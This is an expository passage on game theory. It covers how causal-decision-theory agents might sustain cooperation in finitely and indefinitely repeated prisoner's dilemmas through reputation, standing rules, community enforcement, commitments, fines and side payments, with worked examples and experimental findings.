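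But if A makes the first payment, B has seen a move that she was sure a rational player would not make. She may decide that A is irrational and might make the last payment too. If she thinks the probability of that is above 0.1, she does better to continue, and A was right to pay. Assumptions about how rational players behave don't imply anything about how an irrational player would behave, so they give B no reason to keep that probability below 0.1. Yet backward induction is right for A only if A expects B to keep it below 0.1. Sugden concluded that in some games common knowledge of rationality is impossible.

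Robert Aumann defended the traditional conclusion. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players move in turn and see all earlier moves. That proof assumed that players would choose rationally even at points they knew they would never reach. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), he showed that for the centipede game it is enough to assume rational choices at the points players do reach. If the players could get past the first move, there would be a last point they could reach. The player who moved just before it would know that the game would stop there, and would do better to stop it first. So the players cannot get past the first move.

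The argument about the last round in which anyone cooperates has the same form. It extends Aumann's conclusion to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though players move simultaneously in that game. If they have common knowledge at the start that both will choose rationally, neither ever cooperates.

Ken Binmore accepted that Aumann's conclusion follows from his premises but doubted that the premises describe a rational choice. He argued in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what she thinks would happen if she left it. Leaving it would be evidence of irrationality, which the other players would be foolish to ignore. Aumann had insisted that his theorem implies nothing about what players would do off the path. Binmore replied that the theorem then cannot explain why staying on the path is rational.

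Binmore's point matters more than the theorem for a CDT agent such as Row, because she compares cooperating with defecting by asking what each would cause. She therefore needs probabilities for Column's response to her cooperation even if she ends up defecting. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, recommended reasoning this way, with each player treating the game as a one-player decision problem, assigning a probability to every later choice, and working backwards from those probabilities. If Row is certain that Column will defect in every round whatever she does, she defects too, but that certainty is an extra assumption about Column that isn't part of CDT.

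She can use the same approach to update her beliefs about a partner who has just cooperated unexpectedly. Suppose she starts a three-round game 95% sure that Column defects in every round, apart from slips 2% of the time, and gives a 5% probability to his playing tit for tat. She defects in round 1, and he cooperates. By Bayes' rule, the probability q that he is playing tit for tat is now 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or about 72%. If he is, he will retaliate in round 2, and she can win back his cooperation for round 3 only by cooperating in round 2. Ignoring further slips, cooperating in round 2 and defecting in round 3 has an expected payoff of 4q + 1, while defecting twice has a payoff of 2. She should therefore cooperate in round 2, since q is well above the 1/4 needed to make the two options equal.

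If Row had thought that slips were common and tit for tat very rare, she would have dismissed Column's cooperation as a slip. And if she had given his cooperation a probability of zero, she could not have used Bayes' rule to work out what to believe next. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) reconstructs the argument in answer to Pettit and Sugden, and assumes less about later beliefs. It requires only that the players do not believe they will be irrational in later rounds. This is still too much to assume of Row if Column's moves have given her good evidence that he will go on cooperating.

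### A small chance of meeting tit for tat

Column might also be selfish and cooperate so that Row thinks he plays tit for tat. In a model of this by Kreps and colleagues, there is a probability p that Column can play only tit for tat. Otherwise, he is an ordinary selfish player. Row knows p but not which kind of player she faces.

With two rounds to play, a selfish Column defects in both, since Row will defect in round 2 whatever he does. Row has two sensible plans:

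| Row's plan | Against tit for tat | Against a selfish Column | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 7p + 1 |
| Defect twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4p + 2 |

Row should cooperate in round 1 if p is at least 1/3. The backward argument therefore fails for Row, but a selfish Column still has no reason to cooperate.

A third round gives a selfish Column a reason to cooperate in round 1. Suppose the probability p that Column plays tit-for-tat is 0.7, and Row opens with cooperation. If a selfish Column defects in round 1, Row knows that he is selfish, both defect from then on, and he gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. If he cooperates, she learns nothing about him and cooperates again in round 2, when he defects, and he gets 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Row knows that a selfish Column will do this, but she still does best to cooperate in the first two rounds and defect in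 the third, which is worth 7p + 4, or 8.9. Defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2, so that a tit-for-tat player cooperates again in round 3, is worth 8.8. Defecting throughout is worth 7.

In this short game, Row cooperates in round 1 only if p is at least 2/3. In longer games a much smaller p is enough. Kreps and colleagues proved this by comparing what a selfish Column gets by revealing that he is selfish with what he gets by continuing to imitate tit for tat. The proof below uses the same payoffs as here, with n rounds left including the current one.

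1. If Column defects when tit for tat would have cooperated, Row knows that he is selfish. Backward induction then applies, so he gets at most 5 now and 1 in each later round, or n + 4 in total.
2. Row can always cooperate until Column defects, then defect for ever. This gives her 3n against tit for tat. Against a selfish Column it gives her at worst 0 once and 1 in every other round. Her expected total is therefore at least n − 1 + 2pn. If she has just defected and first has to win back his cooperation, it is at least n − 2 + 2p(n − 1).
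3. A player who copies Row's moves one round late never ends up more than 5 behind her. Row does at least as well against a selfish Column who imitates tit for tat as against one who follows his equilibrium strategy, so the bounds in step 2 still hold if he imitates. He can therefore count on at least n − 7 + 2p(n − 1).
4. If he cooperates now, he gets at worst 0 in this round, plus the amount in step 3 with one round fewer to play. This beats n + 4 whenever n is greater than 6/p + 2.

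So a selfish Column plays exactly like tit for tat as long as more than 6/p + 2 rounds remain. He does this until 62 rounds are left if p is 0.1, or 602 if p is 0.01. Row can still defect early, but each early defection lowers her total payoff. For example, if she defects once and then cooperates while Column retaliates, she gets 5 + 0 over two rounds instead of 3 + 3. This loss limits how often she can defect early in equilibrium.

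Kreps and colleagues combine these limits into a bound on the number of rounds in which either player defects. With these payoffs, the bound is about 32/p + 10, or 330 rounds when p is 0.1, however long the game lasts. In a game of 10,000 rounds with that value of p, both players cooperate in at least 9,670. The bound applies to every *sequential equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is optimal from every point onwards, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. If no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off, defection starts only in the last 6/p + 3 rounds, or 63 when p is 0.1.

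These bounds are loose. In an example with different payoffs, Kreps and colleagues found that their method allows defection in the last ten rounds even if the partner is certain to play tit for tat, although defection should then occur only in the last round.

This result is stronger in one respect than the folk theorem for games with no known end. If the game is long enough, permanent defection by both players is not an equilibrium, because Row would gain by testing whether Column reciprocates.

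But the result depends on what kind of unusual player Row thinks she may be facing. If she instead thought there was a small chance that Column cooperates whatever she does, she would defect in every round. Kreps and colleagues also considered a chance that a player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If only one player might have this preference, the selfish players defect throughout. If each player thinks the other might have it, long cooperation becomes possible, but there is also an equilibrium without it.

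Cooperation is possible even if Row knows that Column is selfish, as long as Column isn't sure that she knows. He imitates tit for tat in the hope of fooling her, and she acts as if fooled because she also gains from the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues showed that this can work even if he knows that she knows, as long as she isn't sure that he does. Cooperation disappears only when Column's selfishness is common knowledge. Two CDT agents who are completely transparent to each other have common knowledge of their selfishness, so this kind of reputation cannot help them.

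The model takes p as given. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* derives it from an evolutionary model that includes rational players and determines the share of tit-for-tat players. For human partners, a p of several percent is quite plausible, since tit for tat was one of the most common strategies in the experiments on games with no known end.

### Limited memory, tolerance and an uncertain end

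Cooperation can also survive if the players cannot count to the last round. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman 1985), each player chooses a machine with a limited number of internal states. After each round, the machine changes state according to the opponent's move, and its state determines its next move. Grim trigger needs only two states. In the ten-round game, the only way to do better against it than by always cooperating is to defect only in round 10, which gains 2. Defecting in both rounds 9 and 10 gains nothing over always cooperating, since 5 + 1 equals 3 + 3.

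A machine that cooperates nine times and then defects has to distinguish round 10 from the earlier rounds, so it needs ten states. If neither player can use more than nine, two grim-trigger machines are in equilibrium and cooperate to the end. Neyman proved that in long games nearly full cooperation is possible even with many more states than rounds. CDT agents can cooperate this way if the limit is real and both know about it, because each player still chooses the best strategy available.

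*Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) instead relaxes the requirement that each player make a best reply. It studies competing firms, but the same idea applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Against grim trigger, a player who cooperates throughout an N-round game earns 2 less than the best possible total, or 2/N less per round. If both players accept any result within 0.05 per round of the best they could do, they can cooperate throughout any game of 40 rounds or more.

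In the last round, a player can get the whole gain of 2 at once by defecting. If the players apply the same tolerance to the remaining rounds, they can cooperate only until 39 are left. A strict CDT agent has no such tolerance and takes the gain, unless the effort of looking for it outweighs the gain.

Neyman later studied players who have no such limits but don't quite share common knowledge of when the game ends. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), every player always knows the number of rounds to within one. With probability close to 1, they know it exactly, know that the other knows it, and so on for a number of levels that is a small fraction of the number of rounds. This departure from common knowledge is enough to allow equilibria that come close to full cooperation. Roughly speaking, each further step of backward induction requires another level of knowledge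 about what the other knows, so the induction stops before it reaches the early rounds. The same result covers any other average payoffs that are feasible and individually rational, so Row and Column still have many equilibria to choose from.

In some games, players can sustain cooperation even when it is common knowledge which round is last. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) studied games that have several equilibria when played once. The players can agree to finish with a good equilibrium if everyone has cooperated and with a bad one if anyone has not. Both endings are credible because each is an equilibrium.

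Suppose, for example, that the 3-unit fine that turned the single game into a stag hunt applies only in the last two of ten rounds. Each of those rounds then has a good equilibrium, worth 3 to each player, and a bad one, worth 1. If the players respond to any earlier defection by playing the bad equilibrium in both rounds, a player who defects in round 8 gains 2 but then loses 4, so both can cooperate from the start. With only one fined round at the end, the gain and the loss would both be 2. Without the fine, the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, so the players cannot use the last rounds to reward cooperation or punish defection.

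### What people do when they know the end

James Andreoni and John Miller tested the reputation model in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). The payoffs were T = 12, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 0, and everyone played 200 rounds. "Partners" played 20 games of ten rounds each, with a new person for each game. "Strangers" met someone new every round, so they could not build a reputation. Two other groups also played ten-round games, but knew that their opponent might be a computer playing tit for tat, with a 50% chance in one group and a 0.1% chance in the other.

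Partners cooperated more than strangers, and the group with a 50% chance of meeting the computer cooperated most, as the model predicts. Andreoni and Miller judged that the model predicts well. Some strangers cooperated too, although they had no reputation to protect, which suggests that some players simply valued cooperating. The strangers' cooperation makes it harder to tell how much of the partners' cooperation was strategic, but it also gives selfish partners a reason to believe that p is positive.

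*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) re-examines earlier experiments and reports a new one, with games of four or eight rounds and two sets of payoffs. People opened with cooperation more often when it was less risky. The paper measures risk as the lowest probability of meeting a conditional cooperator at which grim trigger does as well as permanent defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and N rounds, this probability is 1/(2N − 3), or 1/5 for four rounds and 1/13 for eight. Backward induction leads to defection in round 1 at either length, so it predicts no difference in opening moves. If people learn to reason this way, cooperation should decline as they gain experience.

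With experience, people's behaviour moved in the direction that backward induction predicts. Many settled on cooperating until a chosen round, as long as their partner did, and defecting afterwards. In pairs that had been cooperating, the first defection came earlier over successive games. Learning from each game would produce this pattern. If a player expects her partner to start defecting in round 8, her best reply is to start in round 7, and partners who learn the same lesson move to round 6.

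In practice, this process may not reach round 1. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Cooperation eventually died out, but partial cooperation could last a long time first.

Laboratory sessions are usually too short to show how far defection moves toward the first round as players gain experience. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play online on 20 consecutive weekdays, for up to 400 ten-round games each. The first defection came earlier in the game over the first several days, but its timing stabilized after about a week. About 40% of the players kept cooperating with cooperative partners until late in the game, even though this cost them money.

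Players like these can give a selfish player a reason to cooperate too. Suppose that 40% of partners cooperate to the end unless someone defects on them, and the rest start defecting in round 9. In round 9, Row faces the two-round choice from the reputation model, with p at 0.4, above the threshold of 1/3. With the payoffs used here, she should therefore wait until round 10 to defect. The selfish majority then has no reason to start defecting any earlier, and cooperation stops unravelling.

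The result of Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) fits the reputation model less well. In *Revealed reputations in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, one player moved first in each round and the other responded. The experimenters showed some first movers how their current partner had played in an earlier experiment. In the simple model, a selfish second mover benefits from the first mover's doubt about what kind of player he is, so a record of exploiting cooperators should remove that doubt and cause cooperation to collapse.

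Overall, cooperation went up instead. First movers trusted partners more if they had cooperative records, but did not trust them any less if they had bad ones. A Row who updated by Bayes' rule, and believed that a partner's earlier play predicted his later play, would have responded to both kinds of record.

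## Reputation among changing partners

The records in the experiment by Cox and colleagues showed how a partner had treated other people. Records like these can give a CDT agent a reason to cooperate even if she never meets the same partner twice. If Row defects on Column today, Column can't retaliate, because Row plays someone else tomorrow. But if her later partners hear about it and defect on her in response, her move is a cause of theirs, and she has to consider the harm to herself when she decides. Biologists call this kind of cooperation *indirect reciprocity*.

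Suppose others learn of a defection with probability q, and once they do, every later partner defects on Row. She then gets P instead of R in each later round. Defecting gains her T − R today, so she does at least as well by cooperating if

T − R ≤ q(R − P)δ/(1 − δ).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 8q, so q must be at least 1/4. At δ = 0.9, q must be at least 1/9. At δ = 0.5, q must be 1, and the condition is the same as for a fixed partner who plays grim trigger.

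False reports make cooperation harder to sustain. If Row gets a bad name with probability f each time she cooperates, the lowest q that sustains cooperation rises from (1 − δ)/δ to (1 − δ)/δ + 2f. At δ = 0.8, a false-report rate of 5% raises it from 0.25 to 0.35. It rises because a defection adds less to her risk of a bad name, and because a good name is worth less when she may lose it even if she cooperates.

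These conditions assume that Row's later partners will punish her. Those partners are selfish too, so whether they have a reason to defect on her depends on what their own later partners will see.

### What a record has to show

The simplest record shows only what a player did. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) simulated populations in which randomly chosen players could give up c to provide someone else with a larger benefit b. Helping raised a player's score by one, and refusing lowered it by one. Each player inherited a rule of the form "help anyone whose score is at least k", and players with higher payoffs left more offspring.

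Cooperation did best in small populations. When about ten players saw each act, rules that helped players with a score of zero made up 90% of a population of 20, but 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. In a simpler version, where only a player's last act counts, cooperation can be stable only if q, the probability of knowing the other player's image, is greater than c/b. The populations also went through cycles. While there were no defectors, unconditional helpers did as well as discriminating ones and could spread by chance, which eventually let defectors back in.

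Nowak and Sigmund noted that a player who refuses to help a low scorer lowers her own score. Their simulated players follow their inherited rules regardless, but a CDT agent would refuse only if doing so raised her own expected payoff. Suppose Row's next partner will copy whatever she did last, and she now meets Column, who defected in his last round. Defecting on him gains her 2 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects. In the next round her partner defects, and if she cooperates to repair her record, she gets 0 instead of 3. At δ = 0.8 this is an expected loss of 2.4, which exceeds either gain, so she does better to cooperate with Column despite his record. If everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes defectors, and players have no reason to avoid a bad record.

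A longer record of the same kind does not help. Row will cooperate with cooperators only if a defection on her record lowers her total payoff in later rounds by at least 2, and she will defect on defectors only if it lowers that total by at most 1. The record doesn't show whom she defected on, so the loss is the same in both cases and cannot meet both conditions.

Wolitzky (2022) gives the general result in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory. If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, and records show only a player's own moves, then permanent defection is the only *strict* equilibrium (one in which every player would lose by changing strategy) at any δ. Takahashi proved this for fixed populations, and Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky proved it for populations that players enter and leave. If S were −2 instead of 0, defecting against a defector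 would gain 3, and a later loss between 2 and 3 could meet both conditions. Clark and colleagues found that even in games like that, cooperation survives mistakes only under a tighter condition.

Adding the partner's move to each player's record is enough to support cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, one rule that Wolitzky describes amounts to giving a player a good record as long as she and her partner made the same move in each of her past rounds. Two players with good records cooperate, and any other pair defects. If Row meets a Column with a bad record, both defect, so their moves match and her record stays good. Cooperating with him would get her 0 instead of 1 and spoil her record. With the payoffs used here, this rule supports cooperation whenever δ is at least 1/2. However, a player who cooperates with a defector also gets a bad record, even though she was the victim.

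Rules based on *standing* avoid this by judging a move in light of the partner's reputation. Sugden proposed one in 1986. In a 2004 paper, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules of this kind that keep cooperation stable and found eight, now known as the "leading eight". In a 2006 paper, they analysed why these succeed. The table compares image scoring, in its simple good-or-bad form, with two of the eight, called staying and standing.

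| What the player did | Image scoring | Staying | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good partner | good | good | good |
| Defected on a good partner | bad | bad | bad |
| Cooperated with a bad partner | good | no change | good |
| Defected on a bad partner | bad | no change | no change |

Under the standing rule, a player who has defected regains good standing by cooperating once while a partner in good standing defects on him. Defecting therefore gains him 2 now and loses him 3 in the next round, so cooperating is better if δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as against tit for tat. But here the punishment is credible, because Row gets 5 and keeps her good standing when she defects on a Column who is making amends.

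Records of a player's own moves can also be enough to support cooperation if players may refuse to play. Suppose either player can walk away, which gives both a payoff of 2. Row doesn't want to walk away from someone she expects to cooperate, so the record doesn't need to distinguish justified refusals from opportunistic ones. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky proved that cooperation is then possible for patient players.

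### Punishment without records

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know nothing beyond their own experience. Each player cooperates until someone defects on her, and from then on she defects on everyone. A single defection therefore spreads through the population and eventually reaches the player who started it.

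Suppose four players pair off at random in each round, and Row defects on one of them. In the next round she has a 1/3 chance of meeting the same player again. Otherwise she and her first victim each defect on one of the other two, and from then on all four defect. With the payoffs used here, the prospect of this spread deters Row from defecting if δ is at least about 0.69, compared with 1/2 when there are only two players.

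In a large population, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. Row can exploit cooperators for about 10 rounds in a population of 1,000 and about 20 in a population of a million, so deterring her takes a δ of about 0.93 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. The patience required rises slowly with population size.

A patient player who meets the first defection may prefer to keep cooperating, since this slows the spread of defection. Ellison (1994) dealt with this problem by making the punishment milder, for instance by having everyone return to cooperation after a certain public random signal. If the punishment is just severe enough to leave a player indifferent about starting it, she will prefer to join in once others are defecting. Ellison's version also tolerates rare mistakes.

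Ellison pointed out that a single "crazy" player who always defects would be enough to ruin this arrangement, as Heller and Mohlin (2017) recall in *Observations on Cooperation*. Sugaya and Wolitzky later proved a more general result for anonymous players. If each player has some fixed chance, however small, of being a permanent defector, then in a large enough population every equilibrium has average payoffs close to those of mutual defection, whatever the value of δ.

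The proof compares Row's planned strategy with permanent defection. If she always defects, the other players see what they would see if the population contained one more permanent defector. In a large population, this hardly changes how they play. Her defections therefore have almost no effect on her future payoffs, so a CDT agent in her position defects.

If players recognise their partners and meet each of them often, each pair can play grim trigger. If they meet each partner only rarely, recognition isn't enough, because Row sees one player's move per round and cannot keep track of a whole population in time for punishment to matter. Wolitzky reports that patient players can still sustain cooperation if partners gossip, telling each other what they think of everyone else before they play.

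Experiments give little support to contagious punishment in its pure form. *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2009) compared people who kept one partner for a whole repeated game with people who got a new random partner each round. With experience, cooperation became the norm in the fixed pairs but not among the randomly matched players, even though contagious punishment could in theory have sustained it and some of these players received information about their opponents. Heller and Mohlin cite this as evidence that people do not play contagious strategies.

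Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, had more success with anonymous groups of four, where the effects of a defection soon reach the defector. Their players sustained a good deal of cooperation, and cooperated more when they could see what each identified member of the group had done or could pay to punish a partner directly. Most players punished selectively instead of punishing the whole group.

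### Seeing a few of a partner's past rounds

Heller and Mohlin study a case between full records and none, in which each player learns what happened in a few of her partner's past rounds, as she might through gossip. The population is very large, and a small share of players follow fixed strategies. Cooperation counts as stable only if it survives the presence of these players.

If players see only their partner's own moves, the payoffs used here lead to permanent defection. A player with many past defections is more likely to defect again, and Row gains only 1 by defecting on him, compared with 2 by defecting on someone with a clean record. Selfish players therefore have more reason to defect on partners with good records, and a player who always defects loses nothing by doing so. This conclusion assumes that players respond only to what they see of their partner. Without that assumption,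 Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation is impossible.

When defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, players can sustain cooperation if they see at least two of a partner's past moves. Everyone cooperates with a partner who shows no defections, defects on one who shows two or more, and defects with some intermediate probability on one who shows exactly one. Tolerating single defections makes sense because some players will have one on their record for reasons other than their own strategy.

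The table shows how the result depends on what players see, again with at least two past rounds visible.

| What Row sees of each sampled round | Condition for stable cooperation | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her partner's move | T − R < P − S | no (2 against 1) |
| Only whether both players cooperated | T − R < (R − S)/2 | no (2 against 1.5) |
| Both players' moves | T − R < (R − S)/2 | no (2 against 1.5) |
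| Her partner's move, but only if his opponent cooperated | none | yes |

To see where the second condition comes from, suppose Row defects on a cooperator. She gains 2 but loses 3 each time a later partner defects on her in response. She is deterred only if her defection causes an average of at least 2/3 of a later defection against her. But if others see only that the round went badly, they hold it against her victim as much as against her. Punishment strong enough to deter her then makes each defection cause at least 4/3 further defections on average, and the punishment spreads until almost everyone defects.

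The last row works for any prisoner's dilemma because it hides moves against defectors. Row can punish a defector without harming her reputation, but defecting against a cooperator still harms it. Hiding some moves therefore gives a better result than showing players both players' moves.

This is consistent with the matching-moves rule, which uses both players' moves and does support cooperation with these payoffs. Under that rule, a central record reduces each player's whole history to a single label that everyone sees. In Heller and Mohlin's model, Row has to predict her partner's next move from a few scattered rounds, and she responds to that prediction instead of to a label. Heller and Mohlin conclude that players can't reproduce the labels from their own samples.

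### When observers disagree

Standing works well if everyone agrees about who is good. If players form their own opinions, errors can lead them to disagree and punish each other. Suppose each observer independently misreads a move 5% of the time, and Row is one of the few who wrongly think that Column defected on a good partner. When she punishes him, most observers think she has defected on a good player, so they lower their opinion of her. Anyone who then punishes Row will look unjustified to those who still think well of her, so the disagreement spreads.

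Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, avoid this by having observers judge fewer acts. Before playing, two players can publicly promise each other to cooperate. The promise counts only if both make it, and each gives up some payoff to do so. Observers think well of those who keep a joint promise and badly of those who break one, and they ignore all other moves. If Row distrusts Column, she declines to promise, both defect, and nobody thinks worse of her. Observers can still misread her moves, but they no longer need to share her opinion of Column to judge her fairly.

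A CDT agent has a reason to keep her promise to cooperate because others will refuse to make promises with her if she breaks it. The promise alone gives her no such reason, since breaking it still gains her 2. If a promise costs each player 1, a trusted player gets 2 per round and a distrusted one gets 1. Row should then keep her word if δ is at least 2/3, provided that everyone sees what she does and never trusts a promise-breaker again.

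Krellner and Han tested the arrangement by simulating populations of 100 players who tended to copy more successful ones. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by b. In their standard setting, more than 70% of moves were cooperative for almost all values where b − 1 exceeded the cost of the promise. Cooperation was less common when errors were frequent. The most common strategy was to promise only to trusted partners and to cooperate only after a joint promise.

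Players who were more trusting survived alongside it, and so did a few fakers who made promises in order to break them. When b was very large relative to the cost of the promise, trusting players became more common, which gave the fakers more people to exploit, and cooperation fell somewhat. Krellner and Han suggest that an expensive promise, such as an extravagant wedding, might therefore be useful.

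The model assumes that everyone sees every act and knows without error whether the players made a promise. If either assumption failed, private disagreement could return. A player nobody trusts can recover only if some others are willing to make promises with anyone.

### New names, false reports and lost reputations

A bad record doesn't deter Row if she can get rid of it. On many online platforms she could defect, leave and return under a new name. If people treat newcomers as well as established members, she gains 2 each time and loses nothing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), whose work Wolitzky summarises, studied a remedy in which newcomers always cooperate but established players sometimes defect on them. If this happens with probability x in a newcomer's first round, Row loses 3x on average in that round by returning under a new name. At δ = 0.8, x must be at least 5/6 to deter her. Honest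 newcomers face the same defections, and Friedman and Resnick showed that if mistakes are possible, free new names limit what the players can achieve, however patient they are.

Records also depend on people reporting truthfully. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, so a cheated buyer who left a bad rating risked getting one in return. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found strong evidence of such retaliation in transactions from 2006 and 2007. Sellers disproportionately left their ratings shortly after the buyer did, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings. Harsh punishment can also discourage honest reports. Wolitzky cites work by Ali and Miller in which players can have a reason to report defectors truthfully if the community shuns defectors temporarily, but not if it shuns them permanently.

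In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied reputations that depend on others' doubt about a player's type, like that of the selfish Column who passed for a tit-for-tat player in the finite game. They showed that if others observe moves imperfectly, a player cannot permanently maintain a false reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew her type.

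Suppose Row's partners are 99% sure that she always cooperates, and think the only alternative is that she always defects. Suppose also that they misread 10% of moves. After one apparent defection, they are still about 92% sure that she always cooperates, because they think they most likely misread her move. A strong reputation thus gives Row an incentive to defect occasionally. But two more apparent defections in a row would reduce their confidence to 55% and then 12%, and over a long enough game they can learn how she really behaves. This result doesn't rule out cooperation based on standing or grim trigger, which can work among players who know each other to be selfish.

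Cooperation based on reputation may be close to collapse even when everyone cooperates. Moon and Conitzer (2015) modelled players on a social network, where news of a defection travels from the victim to others who may then punish the defector. They gave an algorithm that finds the largest set of players who can sustain cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that, in the experiments, gradual changes in the parameters could make this set shrink suddenly from all the players to none.

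The condition at the start of this section helps explain this. Suppose news of a defection reaches partners who account for 26% of each player's later rounds. Everyone can cooperate at δ = 0.8, where the required share is 25%, but nobody can at δ = 0.79, where it is about 26.6%. If the players differ, those with the least to lose by defecting stop cooperating first. Their neighbours then have less cooperation to lose, so some of them stop too, and the collapse can spread to players who would have kept cooperating if their neighbours had.

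## Contracts, side payments and mediators

Reputation deters only players who have later partners to lose, but two CDT agents who will play only once can still change the game beforehand. The simplest change, a binding promise by Row to cooperate, does not help her. If Column knows that she has to cooperate, he gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so he defects and she gets 0. If both bound themselves, each would get 3. But each does better by staying free whatever the other does, so the choice of whether to promise is another prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs.

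In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treated commitment as a way of influencing another person's choice. A player gives up some of her freedom so that the other player, who knows this, does better by acting as she wants. An unconditional promise by Row to cooperate doesn't achieve this, because Column still gains 2 by defecting. Row's commitment has to depend on what Column does or change what he gets.

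If Row will see Column's move before she makes hers, she can bind herself to copy it. This gives him a causal reason to cooperate, even if he promises nothing himself. She must be bound because, once he has cooperated, she would gain 2 by defecting. If they move at the same time, she can't copy his move, but each can commit to cooperate if and only if the other makes the same commitment.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both spend locally, each gets 30,000 units. If both spend on global warming, each gets 40,000. If only one spends locally, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. Each would gain from a donation to global warming that goes through only if the other fund makes one too.

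People sometimes respond to promises that nobody can enforce. Casari and Cason (2012), in *Explicit versus Implicit Contracts for Dividing the Benefits of Cooperation*, studied partnerships in which both people had to make an effort and one divided the proceeds. Explicit contracts worked best, but even a non-binding offer of a bonus led more pairs to work hard. A CDT agent who was sure her partner was selfish would ignore such an offer.

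### Fines, damages and deposits

A fine of f on every defection makes defecting worth 5 − f against a cooperator and 1 − f against a defector. Cooperating is dominant if f is greater than T − R = 2. If f is between 1 and 2, the best reply is the opposite of the other player's move, and each player prefers to be the one who defects. A fine below 1 leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Who receives the money also matters. A 3-unit fine that applies only to defecting on a cooperator turns the game into a stag hunt, in which Row still needs some confidence that Column will cooperate. If the defector instead pays the 3 units to the victim as damages, Row no longer needs that confidence.

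| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Row gets 3 by cooperating, whatever Column does, and at most 2 by defecting. An outsider can provide similar insurance. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes work by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz in which an outside party promises payments that make each player's equilibrium strategy dominant. In the stag hunt, the outsider could promise 1.1 to any player who cooperates while the other defects. Row then gets 3 by cooperating instead of 2 by defecting if Column cooperates, and 1.1 instead of 1 if Column defects. The same holds for Column, so both cooperate and the outsider pays nothing.

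Fines and damages are useless if the defector disappears or has no money. To avoid this problem, each player can deposit more than 2 units with a third party, who returns the deposit only if that player cooperates. Charness, Fréchette and Qin point out in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2005) that performance bonds and escrow accounts work this way in construction and real estate.

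Without a third party, the players can exchange hostages. Row gives Column something worth more than 2 to her, and he returns it if she cooperates. It should be worth nothing to him, because he would keep anything he valued whether or not she cooperated. But then he is indifferent between returning it and keeping it, so the arrangement relies on him choosing to return it if she cooperates and keep it if she defects.

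All these penalties require someone to observe who defected. If the enforcer penalises a defector with probability d and mistakenly penalises a cooperator with probability e, the penalty must exceed 2/(d − e) to deter defection. If d is 0.6 and e is 0.1, the penalty must be above 4, and a cooperator loses at least 0.4 on average to wrongful penalties. If d is less than twice e, players who cooperate lose more to wrongful penalties than they gain from cooperating.

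It can also be hard to specify which acts a contract requires. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* avoids this with agreements that only transfer rewards. Suppose Row and Column each sign over a share *a* of their payoffs to the other. Defecting on a cooperator then gets Row 5(1 − *a*), so cooperating is dominant once *a* is above 2/5. At that share, a unit of Column's payoff is worth 2/3 as much to her as a unit of her own. She would have to care about Column's payoff to the same degree to cooperate with a cooperator without the agreement. The enforcer needs to observe the players' payoffs but not their acts.

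### Paying the other player to cooperate

Row and Column can also offer to pay each other for cooperating. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (Varian 1994) describes a *compensation mechanism* in which each player first makes a binding offer of this kind. Both see the offers and then play.

Row has a reason to make an offer even if Column makes none. If she offers him 2.1 to cooperate, he does better by cooperating whatever she does. She then defects and gets 5 − 2.1 = 2.9 instead of 1, while Column gets 2.1. He can do better by offering her 2.1 as well. Both then cooperate without having to trust each other, the payments cancel, and each gets 3.

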